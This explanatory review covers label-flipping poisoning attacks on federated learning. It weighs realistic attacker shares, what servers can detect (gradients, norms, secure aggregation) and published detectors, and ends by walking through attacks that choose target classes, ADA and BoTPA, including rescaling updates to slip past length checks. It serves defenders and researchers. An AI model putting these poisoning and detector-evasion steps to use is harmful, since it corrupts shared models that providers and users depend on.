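Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning*, found that flipped labels did anything from severe damage to almost none, depending on the training settings and the dataset. They also found the attack difficult to counter when the clients' data differed. Nowroozi (2025), in *Federated Learning Under Attack*, reports that label flipping had no significant effect on the accuracy of the server's model and was easy to detect, whereas changing the input features did harm that was harder to notice.

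The two findings are compatible, since the first covers a range of conditions, including some in which flipped labels do almost no damage. But accuracy is a poor measure of damage in this field. Attacks make up roughly 20% of CICIDS2017, a standard dataset of network traffic, so a model that classified all traffic as harmless would be about 80% accurate but have zero recall on attacks.

### How many malicious clients are realistic

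Shejwalkar and colleagues propose a ceiling of 0.1% of clients for tampered data on phones. The smallest share that Tolpegin and colleagues tested was 2%, which is 20 times that ceiling, and dog recall didn't fall at all. The large losses in their table begin at 20%, or 200 times the ceiling.

Shejwalkar and colleagues base their objection partly on cost. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each, rent access to a network of hijacked ones, or build such a network by compromising a popular app. The attacker would then have to avoid antivirus software and the phone maker's checks. Anyone able to do this could make money more directly through bank fraud, stolen logins or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer could reach a large share of clients more easily, but could probably also control the server, and then wouldn't need malicious clients.

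This reasoning is persuasive when attackers need to control the phone's software, but weaker for label flipping, because a phone's owner can mislabel data without breaking into anything. A campaign that recruited willing owners would avoid much of the cost, though it would still need a million of them to reach 0.1% of a billion phones.

Their measurements support the objection too. Malicious clients with very large datasets caused the losses of 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on Purchase. In the CIFAR-10 runs, each malicious client trained on 50,000 relabelled examples, while an honest client held about 50. When the researchers capped the poisoned data at more plausible sizes, the effect on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST was negligible, even when 1% of clients were malicious.

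Two features of this study limit how far its results apply to dogs and cats. First, all its attacks aimed to lower general accuracy. According to the paper's appendix, simple label flipping can still plant a backdoor in a defended system, even though flips meant to cause general damage fail against an undefended one. Second, the study measures damage by comparing the highest accuracy reached in any round with and without the attack, which hides swings between rounds. If Tolpegin and colleagues had scored each run by its best round, most of the damage at 10% would have disappeared, because every run contains many rounds with no malicious client.

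The best round is the right measure if the provider tests the model after every round and releases the best version, which would have roughly the accuracy in the study. But to keep the model accurate on dogs, the provider has to choose that version by dog recall.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* also argues that research overstates the danger, but it treats 1% to 10% of clients being malicious as realistic, which is 10 to 100 times the ceiling for tampered data. Its simulations use 100 clients with different data, computing power and connections, and the server draws ten of them per round. Results for undefended systems still matter because all 14 federated learning platforms it covers offer plain averaging, and only three list a form of robust aggregation as a security feature.

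Two calculations in the paper show how much random sampling weakens an attacker. If each round draws ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to be 99% sure that at least four of the ten are malicious. The chance that a given client is drawn five rounds in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

The second figure is for one particular client, so it overstates the difficulty of an attack with more malicious clients. If 10 of the 100 clients are malicious, a round has a 67% chance of including at least one of them, and five consecutive rounds have a 13% chance of all doing so. Label flipping doesn't need consecutive rounds, because the false labels stay in a client's data between the rounds it takes part in.

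This paper's published experiments cover only backdoors, although its software includes label flipping. Under realistic conditions, several backdoors remained effective on images and text, while results on tabular data depended much more on the attack. More malicious clients didn't always make an attack stronger. One backdoor on shopping records worked well at only one share of malicious clients, but at that share the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which would have exposed the attack. Label flipping may be at least as sensitive to these conditions, because it has to compete with honest labels and a backdoor mostly doesn't, but the paper doesn't test this.

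The paper recommends reporting the average and spread over the last tenth of training instead of the final round alone. In a 200-round run, that means the last 20 rounds. With 5 malicious clients among 50, about eight of those rounds would include a malicious client. Reporting the average and spread would distinguish a lasting loss of dog recall from a drop caused by the clients that happened to be drawn in the final round.

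The benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues can't show how much damage 0.1% of clients would do, because every client in it takes part in every round. It therefore lacks the long stretches of rounds with only honest clients that protect a federation of phones. Its low success rates for label flipping are still informative, since the attack did poorly even with malicious clients in every round, though the defences were partly responsible.

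### When a small share is enough

f can be higher than the malicious share of all clients, partly because malicious phones may be available more often than honest ones. Suppose 0.1% of phones are malicious and always available, but only 5% of honest phones are available during the day. Malicious phones then make up about 2% of the phones the server can choose from. Tolpegin and colleagues found no loss of recall for the dog class at 2%, so availability alone doesn't make the attack work on a common class.

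Rare classes are more vulnerable to flipped labels. In a federation of a million phones, an attacker with 0.1% of them controls 1,000. If only 2,000 honest phones hold examples of some class, and each phone holds about the same number, then f, the attacker's share of that class's examples, is one third. If only 500 honest phones hold any, f is two thirds, and the model should learn the wrong label even for clear examples. The experiment by Fung and colleagues, with one honest client per digit, is an extreme case. On a real keyboard, a word used by a small community would be a more likely target than a common word.

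Shejwalkar and colleagues found tampered data harmless in small federations, where the ceiling doesn't apply. But they assumed that the tampered data came from a small percentage of the customers of 50 simulated institutions. Even when they placed all of those customers with a few institutions, the honest institutions far outnumbered the affected ones. They did not consider a federation of three in which one member's own labels are wrong.

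*BRFID* (2026) studies label flipping in intrusion detection, where one of three clients marks attack traffic as harmless. An insider or a compromised supplier could cause this by tampering with the client's labelling. Each client trains 100 decision trees rather than sending updates to a neural network. The trees classify traffic through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the server pools all 300.

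Suppose the pooled trees decide by simple majority and the 100 corrupted trees always vote "harmless". The pool then recognises an attack only if more than 150 of the 300 trees vote for it, and all of those votes must come from the 200 honest trees. More than 75% of the honest trees must therefore agree, compared with just over 50% without an attacker. The pool would still catch obvious attacks but miss ambiguous ones. The rule for f gives the same threshold. With a third of the labels flipped, the model changes its answer for any example whose correct probability is below 75%.

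People therefore disagree about realistic shares of malicious participants largely because they have different federations in mind. In a federation of a billion phones, the cost estimates and the experiments both suggest that flipping the labels of a common class does very little damage. In a federation of a handful of companies or hospitals, one malicious participant can, without hijacking any phones, make up a share at which Tolpegin and colleagues measured losses of 25 to 50 points.

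### Documented incidents

Tolpegin and colleagues cite the real case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the Twitter users it talked to. Malicious users quickly taught it offensive and racist language. The case shows that people who can reach a model's training data will poison it for amusement, without the financial motives that the cost argument considers. But Tay wasn't trained by federated learning, and its users supplied offensive text rather than changing the labels on existing examples.

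Neither Shejwalkar and colleagues nor *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* describes a label flipping attack on a working federated system, although both set out to compare research with practice. Their evidence on damage comes from simulations with public datasets, partly because data from real deployments are private. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare or ineffective, because a provider that tracks only overall accuracy could fail to notice that its model misclassifies much of one class, and a provider that did notice would have little reason to publish it.

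## Why the attack is called invisible, and what the server can still see

Tolpegin and colleagues write that label flipping lets attackers stay "under the radar", and Jebreel and colleagues call it easy to perform and hard to detect. Some researchers go further and write "invisible", but they use the word loosely. Sun, Ochiai and Esaki (2021), in *Decentralized Deep Learning for Multi-Access Edge Computing*, apply it to a backdoor triggered by natural features of car photos, such as racing stripes. That attacker writes the update directly and trains it to get past an anomaly detector. A client that only flips labels follows the normal training procedure and does nothing to disguise the result. If the attack goes unnoticed, it is because of what the server receives or what its operator checks.

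### Hidden data and labels

The attack is invisible in the most literal sense because the server receives only updates, as Li, Yu and colleagues explain in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), and can't compare a picture of a dog with its label "cat". The pictures are also unaltered, so a search for tampered pixels would find nothing, even on the client's own device.

However, an update reveals a good deal about the labels behind it. In the gradient on the constant b_dog, each image labelled "dog" contributes p_dog − 1, and every other image contributes p_dog. Adding these up over a client's images gives

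gradient on b_dog = Σ p_dog(x) − (number of images labelled "dog")

The sum of the probabilities is the number of dogs the model predicts among the client's images. Suppose a client holds 1,000 images, including 100 dogs and 100 cats, and the model's predictions are right on average. For an honest client, the two terms cancel. If the client relabels all its dogs as cats, the gradient is +100 for dog and −100 for cat. The server can then tell that the client has 100 fewer "dog" labels and 100 more "cat" labels than the model predicts. Real updates combine many training steps, so the server can only estimate these numbers roughly.

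*Fed-Listing* (2026) shows that a server can estimate a client's mix of labels from its output-layer gradients. The paper treats this as a privacy leak in graph neural networks, which learn from data arranged as networks. If a client had relabelled its dogs as cats, the estimate would show no dogs and twice the usual number of cats. That would stand out if all the clients held similar data.

### Small changes in accuracy

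Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this attack. In the experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, 10% malicious clients lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. That is less than the standard error of about 0.4 points for a model that is right 78% of the time on a test set of 10,000 images.

Dog recall is far more informative. It fell by about six points in the same runs, and its standard error is about 1.5 points with 1,000 test photographs of dogs. With only 100, the standard error would be 4.6 points, and a provider could again miss the loss.

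To test each class, the provider needs labelled examples it trusts. Jebreel and colleagues object that realistic test data would require the server to know how the clients' data are distributed, which conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. This objection is strong for a keyboard model, which learns from private messages, but weaker for a model that recognises dogs, because the provider can measure dog recall with a few hundred typical photographs, whatever share of the clients' pictures are dogs.

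For models that generate images of a requested class, *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) shows mathematically why an obvious test can miss the attack. Let β be the share of dogs that flipped labels mix into what the model learns as "cat". The generated cats shift towards real dogs in proportion to β, but their deviation from real cats grows only in proportion to β². At β = 0.1, the shift scales with 0.1 and the deviation with 0.01. A provider that compares generated cats with real cats would therefore notice little. Comparing them with real dogs would give a stronger signal, but a provider would think to do this only if it already suspected this pair of classes.

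### A few weights among millions

The update comes from ordinary training, and most of its entries have little to do with dogs or cats in particular. ResNet18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million parameters when set up for ten classes. Only 1,026 of them, or about 0.01%, are the output-layer weights and constants for dog and cat.

Jebreel and colleagues measured how visible a label flip is in different parts of an update. One client trained ResNet18 on its CIFAR-10 images twice, first with correct labels and then with cats relabelled as dogs. The table compares the gradients from the two runs, which are the changes in the parameters divided by the step size.

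| Part of the model | Length, correct labels | Length, flipped labels | Angle between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 351,123 | 351,107 | 0.4° |
| Output layer | 73 | 100 | 69° |
| Output weights for dog and cat | 23 | 64 | 115° |
| Output weights for the other classes | 55 | 66 | 18° |

The gradients for the whole model are practically identical with and without flipped labels. For the dog and cat weights, the gradient with flipped labels is 2.8 times as long and points in a largely opposite direction. The angle between the two gradients is smaller than the 180° produced by a single relabelled photograph, because the client's other images push these weights the same way in both runs.

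The figures for the whole model probably exaggerate the similarity. With the step size of 0.01 in these experiments, a length of 351,123 would mean that a typical parameter changed by about 1 in a single round, far more than such a network's weights normally change. The calculation may have included the running statistics that ResNet18 keeps about its internal activations, which depend much less on the labels. Plots of whole ResNet18 updates in the same paper also fail to separate honest from malicious clients, but they may have the same problem. For a digit classifier with only 22,000 parameters, whole updates from honest and malicious clients were easy to separate. A large model probably helps to hide the flip, but these measurements don't establish by how much.

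### The length of an update

Flipped updates can also stand out by their length, or norm (the square root of the sum of their squared entries). In *Semi-Targeted Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning via Backward Error Analysis*, Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma (2022) plotted the lengths of honest and flipped updates and reported that flipped ones tend to be longer. They simulated 100 clients with 500 images each, and the server drew ten clients per round.

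The attack in that study began only after the global model had stopped improving, which makes detection easier because flipped labels stand out most when the model is already accurate. The network also had only four layers, so the output layer probably made up more of the update than it does in ResNet18. These two differences may explain why Jebreel and colleagues found almost no difference in length.

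A server can reject every update above a certain length. A client that only changes labels has no direct control over the length of its update, but an attacker who writes the update can shrink it below the limit. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, shrinking weakened the attack on handwritten digits but not on Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, so a length limit is not a dependable defence against such an attacker. The limit can also exclude honest clients, such as someone who photographs a rare breed that the model often gets wrong, because their updates will be long too.

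### Cover from unusual honest clients

Suppose an honest client has 200 cats and no dogs, while a malicious client has 100 cats, and 100 dogs that it has relabelled as cats. Both clients' labels are all "cat", but their gradients differ because their pictures differ. If the model gives the honest client's cats an average p_dog of 0.2, that client's gradient on b_dog is 200 × 0.2 = +40, compared with +100 for the malicious client. As the model improves, the honest client's gradient falls towards zero and the malicious client's stays near 100. But a malicious client with only a few dogs can produce a smaller gradient than an honest client with many ambiguous cats, and then no threshold will separate them.

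*GShield* identifies this variation among honest clients as a major weakness of existing defences. The system records the range of similarity among clients' updates in the opening rounds and later rejects updates outside that range. This works only if the opening rounds contain no malicious clients, which the server can't verify. The review *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) warns that removing outliers can exclude honest clients when their data differ widely. For label flipping, it recommends a check against a small trusted dataset, but when data are non-IID, only if that dataset resembles the data the system will encounter.

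### Secure aggregation

The server loses all these signals if it can't see individual updates. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic methods that let the server learn the sum of the clients' updates without learning any single one. It is meant to protect clients from a server that follows the rules but tries to infer private data from what it receives.

In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C want to report +0.2, +0.1 and −0.1 for some parameter. A and B agree on 7, A and C on 4, and B and C on 2.

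| Client | True value | Value sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | 0.2 + 7 + 4 = 11.2 |
| B | +0.1 | 0.1 − 7 + 2 = −4.9 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.1 − 4 − 2 = −6.1 |
| Sum | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server gets the correct total even though each value it receives is meaningless on its own. Real protocols draw the numbers from a huge range and can repair the sum if a phone disconnects. To get a weighted average, each client multiplies its values by nₖ / n before adding the random numbers. In the notation of *Fractional-Order Federated Learning* (2026), the server then learns only Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Θₖ, where Θₖ is client k's trained model, and this sum is all it needs for plain averaging.

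This helps hide a malicious client. In the earlier example, one of ten clients relabelled a photograph of a dog, and the average coefficient on the dog weights was −0.169 instead of −0.269. Ten honest clients would produce the same −0.169 if the model already gave their photographs an 83% probability of "dog". The server can't tell from the sum alone which of these happened.

*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) stresses that secure aggregation doesn't prevent poisoning and recommends combining it with robust aggregation and anomaly detection. Combining them is difficult because, as *Privacy-Preserving and Verifiable Approximate Distributed Coded Computing* (2026) points out, most robust aggregation rules assume access to raw or lightly processed updates.

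Researchers have proposed several compromises. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes two of them, PEAR and FedGT. PEAR computes similarities between updates while they remain encrypted. FedGT uses group testing, which finds a few bad items by checking groups instead of individuals. If each client belongs to several groups, the server can look for clients that the suspicious groups share.

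*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) has clients report the global model's loss on their own data. The server uses these reports, without inspecting updates, to adjust the reputations of the clients that trained in the previous round. This is compatible with secure aggregation, but probably weak against a one-way flip, because misclassifying more dogs raises the average loss only slightly and the malicious clients calculate their reports from the false labels.

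Some privacy schemes hide even more from the server. *RAIN* (2026) considers one in which clients add noise to their updates and a shuffling step then removes their identities. The noise disturbs the directions that detectors compare, and without identities the server can't track each client's behaviour over time. RAIN splits the aggregation between two servers and doesn't rely on the geometry of the updates.

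### Plotting the weights of one class

When the server does receive individual updates, it can look directly at the output layer. Tolpegin and colleagues proposed the following procedure for a suspected source class, here dog:

1. For each client, subtract the global model from the model it returned, and keep only the entries for the dog class in the output layer.
2. Collect these entries from many clients over many rounds.
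3. Standardise each entry by subtracting its mean across the collection and dividing by its standard deviation. This stops a few weights with large changes from dominating.
4. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the collected points differ most. Plot each point by its position along the top two.

On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, with 2% to 20% malicious clients, the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster. Collecting updates across rounds helps a lot, because a single round contains only five. Rounds 10 to 200 contain about 950, of which about 19 come from a single malicious client among 50. The clusters stayed distinct even though the model changed over those rounds.

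The server must either suspect a particular source class or repeat the analysis for every class, which means 100 plots for a model with 100 classes. It doesn't have to guess the target class, because flipping a dog label changes the gradient on the dog weights in the same way whatever the new label is.

The procedure also relies on someone to look at a plot and decide whether it shows two clusters and which one is malicious. The paper gives no error rates for that decision. Its experiments used only IID data, where honest updates resemble one another. PCA keeps the largest differences between updates, whatever causes them, so if clients differ more in how many dogs they photograph than in how they label them, the plot will mainly reflect the number of dogs.

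### Clustering the two suspected classes

Jebreel and colleagues automated both decisions in a detector known as LFighter. For IID and moderately non-IID data, it works as follows in each round:

1. For every class, add up the lengths of all clients' gradients on that class's output weights. Treat the two classes with the largest totals as the suspected pair.
2. Divide the clients into two groups according to their gradients for that pair, with a standard clustering algorithm called k-means.
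3. For each client, find the largest angle between its gradient and that of any other client in its group. Average these angles over the group, and multiply by the group's share of all clients.
4. Discard the group with the lower score, and average the updates of the other.

The first step works because the gradients for the flipped classes stay large as training goes on. The score is based on the assumptions that malicious clients are the minority and that they resemble one another more than honest clients do. For example, if 14 honest clients have an average angle of 80° and six malicious clients have an average angle of 40°, the honest group scores 0.7 × 80 = 56 and the malicious group scores 0.3 × 40 = 12, so LFighter discards the malicious group.

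The tests covered handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, with up to 50% malicious clients. One measure of instability was the standard deviation of source-class recall during training divided by its mean. On IID CIFAR-10 data with 40% malicious clients, the ratio was 0.26 with plain averaging and 0.14 with LFighter, close to the 0.13 without an attack. With moderately non-IID data, it was 0.28 with plain averaging and 0.15 with LFighter.

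LFighter discards one of the two groups in every round, even if every client is honest. In the tests without malicious clients, this hardly affected how steady recall was. But if a few honest clients consistently have unusual photographs, LFighter could exclude them repeatedly.

When each client holds only one class, LFighter instead allows any number of groups and looks for two whose largest gradients concern the same class. If some clients relabel 7s as 1s, they form one group and the honest holders of 1s form the other, and LFighter discards the smaller. This worked in a test with ten clients per digit.

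LFighter also discards any client that doesn't fit into a group. In the experiment by Fung and colleagues, only one honest client held each digit, so this rule would probably remove the honest clients and keep the two malicious ones, which resemble each other. Jebreel and colleagues assume that there are fewer malicious clients than clients that hold the target class, which rules out such cases.

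### Comparing clients with one another

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer (2022), in *FL-Defender*, developed a detector that doesn't need to identify a pair of classes. It compares the directions of the clients' output-layer gradients:

1. Calculate the cosine similarity between every two clients' gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
2. Each client now has a list of similarities to all the clients. Reduce each list to two numbers with PCA.
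3. Take the median of each of the two numbers as the centre. Measure how closely each client's pair of numbers points in the same direction as the centre, and add the result to that client's total from earlier rounds.
4. Subtract the first quartile of all the totals, which is the value that a quarter of them fall below. Set negative results to zero, and use what remains as the clients' weights in the average.

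Honest clients' gradients are more similar to each other than to malicious clients' gradients, and malicious clients' gradients are also more similar to each other than to honest ones. A list of one client's similarities to all the others therefore differs consistently between the two groups, even when most of each gradient is unrelated to the attack. Of the four feature sets in the study, only these similarity lists clearly separated flipped from honest updates when the data was non-IID.

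The next table shows results with four malicious clients among 20. These clients relabelled dogs as cats in the CIFAR-10 runs and positive reviews as negative in the film review runs.

| Data | Source-class recall, plain averaging | Source-class recall, FL-Defender | Source-class recall, FL-Defender without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 44.0% | 65.1% | 67.6% |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 44.2% | 58.1% | 66.2% |
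| Film reviews, IID | 46.0% | 86.4% | 86.1% |

FL-Defender prevented almost all the damage with IID data. With non-IID data, the attack still reduced dog recall by about eight points. Against backdoors on non-IID CIFAR-10 data, FL-Defender did better than the other defences in the study, but all of them performed poorly.

The quartile rule gives about a quarter of the clients no weight, whether or not any of them is malicious. This fits the paper's assumption that at most 20% are malicious. If more than 25% were, some malicious clients would keep their influence even if FL-Defender ranked every client correctly.

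### How the detectors fare in later comparisons

Each of these results comes from the people who designed the detector. Zhang and colleagues criticise this practice across the field because, in most papers, researchers test a defence against only a few attacks and in settings they chose themselves.

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) compares two of the three detectors with a new one it proposes. Eight of 20 clients were malicious, all clients took part in every round, and the model was ResNet18. The table gives overall accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all 100 rounds.

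| Method | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Tolpegin and colleagues' method | 70.3% | 53.6% |
| LFighter | 70.0% | 64.6% |
| AntiFLipper | 70.1% | 68.2% |

With IID data, all three detectors performed about equally well. With non-IID data, the method of Tolpegin and colleagues lost nearly all its advantage over plain averaging, as expected of a method that relies on honest updates being similar. LFighter lost about five points. On handwritten digits, every detector in the table reached about 97% with both kinds of data.

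This comparison has several weaknesses as evidence about relabelling dogs as cats. The malicious clients swapped all ten classes in pairs, but LFighter examines only two classes per round. Tolpegin and colleagues' method ends with a plot, so Rahman and colleagues must have added a rule for acting on it. They also describe LFighter as reweighting clients by their distance from a centre. That fits FL-Defender better, but they don't list FL-Defender among the methods they tested, so there is some doubt about which method they ran.

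In AntiFLipper, each client measures how often the global model's predictions match the client's own labels and reports that accuracy to the server. A client with false labels reports a low figure and loses influence. In the runs with a fixed attack, this flagged every malicious client and no honest ones. The method works only if the client's software protects the measurement from tampering.

The swaps made AntiFLipper's task much easier than a one-way flip would. Swapping every label can lower the reported accuracy by 60 points or more. Suppose instead that a tenth of a client's images are dogs, and the model classifies 69% of dogs correctly and 20% as cats. Relabelling the dogs as cats lowers the reported accuracy by only (69 − 20) / 10 = 4.9 points. The penalty depends on the square of the difference from the average, so it would be more than 100 times smaller for this flip. An honest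 client with slightly unusual photographs could easily differ from the average by as much.

### Where "invisible" is accurate

The attack is invisible when the system uses secure aggregation and tests only overall accuracy, because the server sees neither the malicious update nor the loss of dog recall. If the provider has enough trusted photographs of dogs, it can discover the damage, but it still can't tell which clients caused it.

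Calling the attack invisible is nearly accurate for a large federation of phones, even without secure aggregation, because the owners' photographs differ a great deal and the server rarely receives updates from the same phone twice. If it draws 50 phones per round from a million, a given phone takes part about once in 20,000 rounds. FL-Defender's running totals would rarely contain more than one round per phone, and AntiFLipper, which excludes a client only after six suspicious rounds, would almost never exclude any. In the experiments with these two detectors, every client took part in every round.

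The server can detect the attack when the members are companies or hospitals that hold similar data and send it their individual updates, so "invisible" is the wrong word in that setting. Every member takes part in every round, so the server quickly builds up a record of each. If a member relabels a common class, its output-layer gradients for two classes consistently conflict with everyone else's, and three published methods can detect this. If the members' data differ strongly, the same methods miss more attacks and exclude more honest members. Detection also becomes unreliable when only one or two members hold the relabeled class, because the server has little honest data to compare a suspicious update with.

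## Choosing which two classes to confuse

An attacker may want a model to misclassify one class without caring which class it predicts instead. A spammer, for example, doesn't mind which folder the mail lands in as long as it isn't the spam folder. Sun and colleagues call this a semi-targeted attack, in which the source class is given and the attacker picks whichever target class works best. They propose choosing the class closest to the source class in latent space. Tolpegin and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because the pair of classes their model confused most often was not reliably the easiest to attack.

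### Why distance should matter

Consider a model with two features and three classes. In latent space, its photographs of dogs average (2, 1), its cats (1, 2) and its trucks (−1, 0). Suppose the output layer assigns every photograph to the class with the nearest average. It does this if the weights of each class equal the class average μ_c and the constant is minus half that average's squared length:

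z_c = μ_c · φ(x) − ‖μ_c‖² / 2

For a photograph exactly at the dog average, the score of class c is then lower than the dog score by half the squared distance between the dog average and the class c average. The cat average is √2 ≈ 1.4 away, so the cat score is lower by 1. The truck average is √10 ≈ 3.2 away, so the truck score is lower by 5.

Suppose a malicious client trains only the output weights on this photograph, with a step size of 0.1. The model predicts "cat" after two steps if the client labels the photograph "cat", and "truck" after seven steps if the client labels it "truck". This difference matters more once the clients' updates are averaged. In a round with nine honest clients whose models barely change, only a tenth of the malicious client's change reaches the global model. To change the global model's prediction in one round, the client would have to shift the gap between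 the two scores by 10 to get "cat" and by 50 to get "truck".

Sun and colleagues expect a nearby target class to need a smaller malicious update, which is harder to notice and more likely to still have an effect after averaging. In this example, choosing the nearby class makes the update only a little harder to notice. The gradient has a length of 2.3 for the false label "cat" and 2.8 for the false label "truck", but only 0.9 for the correct label, so both false labels stand out.

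The second benefit holds within a single round but is less certain over many rounds. Just after the model switches to "cat" or "truck", one honest step on the same photograph switches it back to "dog", so honest clients can reverse a short distance as easily as the attacker crossed it. For clear photographs, by the rule for f, training also settles at the same point whatever the target class is. Distance has a lasting effect mainly on ambiguous photographs, because honest clients' photographs of real cats already supply "cat" labels for features that some dogs share.

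### The Attacking Distance-aware Attack

Sun and colleagues call their method the Attacking Distance-aware Attack, or ADA. In its full-knowledge version, the malicious client holds examples of every class, drawn from the same distribution as everyone else's. The attack has four steps:

1. Once the global model has stopped improving, the client passes its own images through the feature extractor.
2. It averages the feature vectors of each class. If D_c is the client's set of examples of class c, the average is μ_c = (1/|D_c|) · Σ φ(x), summed over D_c.
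3. It calculates the attacking distance between the source class and every other class, AD(c, c′) = ‖μ_c − μ_c′‖.
4. It relabels its source-class examples as the nearest class, trains, and rescales the update to the length of a typical honest one.

If the client has two dogs with feature vectors (3, 2) and (1, 0), their average is (2, 1). This is 1.4 from the earlier cat average and 3.2 from the truck average, so the client relabels its dogs as cats.

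ADA needs more access than ordinary label flipping, because the client has to read the global model and rewrite its own update. An attacker who can only change labels could still guess that dogs resemble cats, but that guess might not match the model's latent space.

### Estimating distance from gradients

A client that has only dog data can't calculate the other classes' averages. In Sun and colleagues' method for this partial-knowledge setting, the client tries each wrong label on its dog data, calculates the gradient for the output-layer weights, and chooses the label with the shortest gradient. The assumption is that a label requiring only a small change to the weights belongs to a nearby class. In the example, the method chooses "cat".

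The output-layer formula shows what this estimate measures. For one photograph and an assigned label c, the squared length of the gradient is

‖φ(x)‖² · (1 + Σⱼ pⱼ² − 2p_c)

Only the last term depends on c, so the shortest gradient belongs to the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. With many dogs, the method chooses roughly the class with the highest average probability. It ranks classes by how readily the model already mistakes dogs for them, not by the distance between class averages. The two rankings agree in the example because the output layer there uses distance, but they may differ in a trained network.

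### Results with one malicious client in a hundred

The source class was the digit 2 in MNIST, pullovers in Fashion-MNIST and birds in CIFAR-10. One of the 100 clients was malicious, and ten clients were drawn per round, so the malicious one took part about once every ten rounds. The score is the share of source-class test images that the global model assigned to the target class in the best of 50 rounds.

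| Dataset | Ordinary flipping | Flipping with rescaled updates | ADA, full knowledge | ADA, partial knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.387 | 0.553 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.148 | 0.211 | 0.695 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.192 | 0.292 | 0.463 | 0.494 |
| Average | 0.140 | 0.185 | 0.515 | 0.361 |

When the attacker had full knowledge, ADA's average success rate was 0.515, against 0.140 for ordinary flipping. ADA also rescales its updates, so it is fairer to compare it with ordinary flipping with rescaling, which averaged 0.185. By that comparison, ADA was 2.8 times as successful. Its advantage shrank with more malicious clients, and when they made up 10% of the total, ADA averaged 0.847 and ordinary flipping 0.657. *Attacking-Distance-Aware Attack* (Sun, Ochiai and Sakuma, 2024) extended the tests to five datasets and three network designs and again reported a 2.8-fold gain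 at the lowest attack frequency.

The partial-knowledge version failed on Fashion-MNIST, where its score of 0.037 was well below the average for ordinary flipping. Sun and colleagues suggest that this dataset's latent space is harder to infer. But the same method scored 0.900 there with 5% malicious clients and 0.772 with 10%, so it can't have chosen badly every time. A confident model gives every wrong class a probability close to zero, so a slightly different global model could have changed the choice. The paper reports one figure per setting and no spread, so the low score may also have come from an unlucky run.

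The two flipping columns are averages over different target classes. The comparison therefore shows that choosing by distance beats choosing at random, but not that it finds the best target. The scores also include the model's ordinary mistakes, which are probably most common for the nearest class.

In the CIFAR-10 runs with 1% malicious clients, accuracy on the nine other classes was 0.709 under full-knowledge ADA but 0.590 under ordinary flipping. One client in a hundred relabeling birds is unlikely to lower accuracy on the other classes by 12 points, so the two attacks may have started from models of different quality. The large gains on the other two datasets don't have this problem, because accuracy there was almost the same under both attacks.

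### Relabelling other classes as well

The distance between two classes changes during training, and an attacker can try to reduce it. Sun, Sugrim and colleagues (2024), in *Partner in Crime*, present an attack called BoTPA that also relabels some of the classes outside the chosen pair. If the pair is dog and cat, it works as follows:

1. The malicious clients relabel their dogs as cats, and the attacker trains a stand-in model on their combined data.
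2. For each other class, the attacker measures how closely the gradients of its images point in the same direction as those of the dogs. The most similar classes, perhaps horses and deer, become "intermediate" classes.
3. Images in the intermediate classes get soft labels, which divide the label between two classes. The share that goes to "cat" is the average cosine similarity between the class's output scores and those of the dogs. If the similarity is negative, the label stays as it was.
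4. The clients train as usual.

Suppose the similarity for horses is 0.2, so a photograph of a horse gets the label "80% horse, 20% cat". Its coefficient on the cat weights changes from p_cat to p_cat − 0.2, a fifth of the change from a complete flip. This raises the cat score for horses and for anything with similar features, including dogs. In effect, the attacker adds "cat" labels near the dogs without more photographs of dogs.

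The tests used 20 clients for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ten for a set of images of colon tissue. They covered every pair of classes, and the paper reports the pair with the median relative gain for each share of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, BoTPA raised the share of source-class images assigned to the target class from 13.2% to 15.2% with 5% malicious clients, and from 31.4% to 43.1% with 30%. Over all three datasets, the median gains were between 15% and 42% of the original rate, or about 2 to 12 percentage points. (The abstract gives the upper figure as 36.9%, but the results include a rise from 19.4% to 27.5%.)

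A control experiment supports the idea that similarity matters. When the attacker gave soft labels to randomly chosen images from the other classes, the gains were smaller, and the dog-to-cat attack became weaker than ordinary label flipping. Plots of the Fashion-MNIST latent space also show the source and target classes closer together under BoTPA.

A drawback of using intermediate classes is that the attacker has to relabel more images. BoTPA used four on CIFAR-10, so a malicious client with IID data could alter the labels of half its images instead of a tenth. *Partner in Crime* reports a negligible effect on overall accuracy, but ordinary flipping barely changes it either.

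The relative gains were largest for pairs on which ordinary flipping had done poorly. On the tissue images with 30% malicious clients, the largest was from 12.6% to 30.9%. The paper lists dog to cat among these pairs, which suggests that two similar classes can be comparatively hard to confuse by ordinary flipping. It leaves the question of why pairs differ to future work.

### The most confused pair was not the easiest to attack

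Tolpegin and colleagues chose three pairs of classes from each dataset according to how often the model trained without an attack mistook the source class for the target class. They expected dog to cat, with 200 mistakes in 1,000, to be the most vulnerable pair on CIFAR-10. But airplane to bird, with only 16, lost the most recall at four of the six shares of malicious clients they compared. They concluded that how often a model confuses two classes without an attack doesn't necessarily predict how well an attack on them will work.

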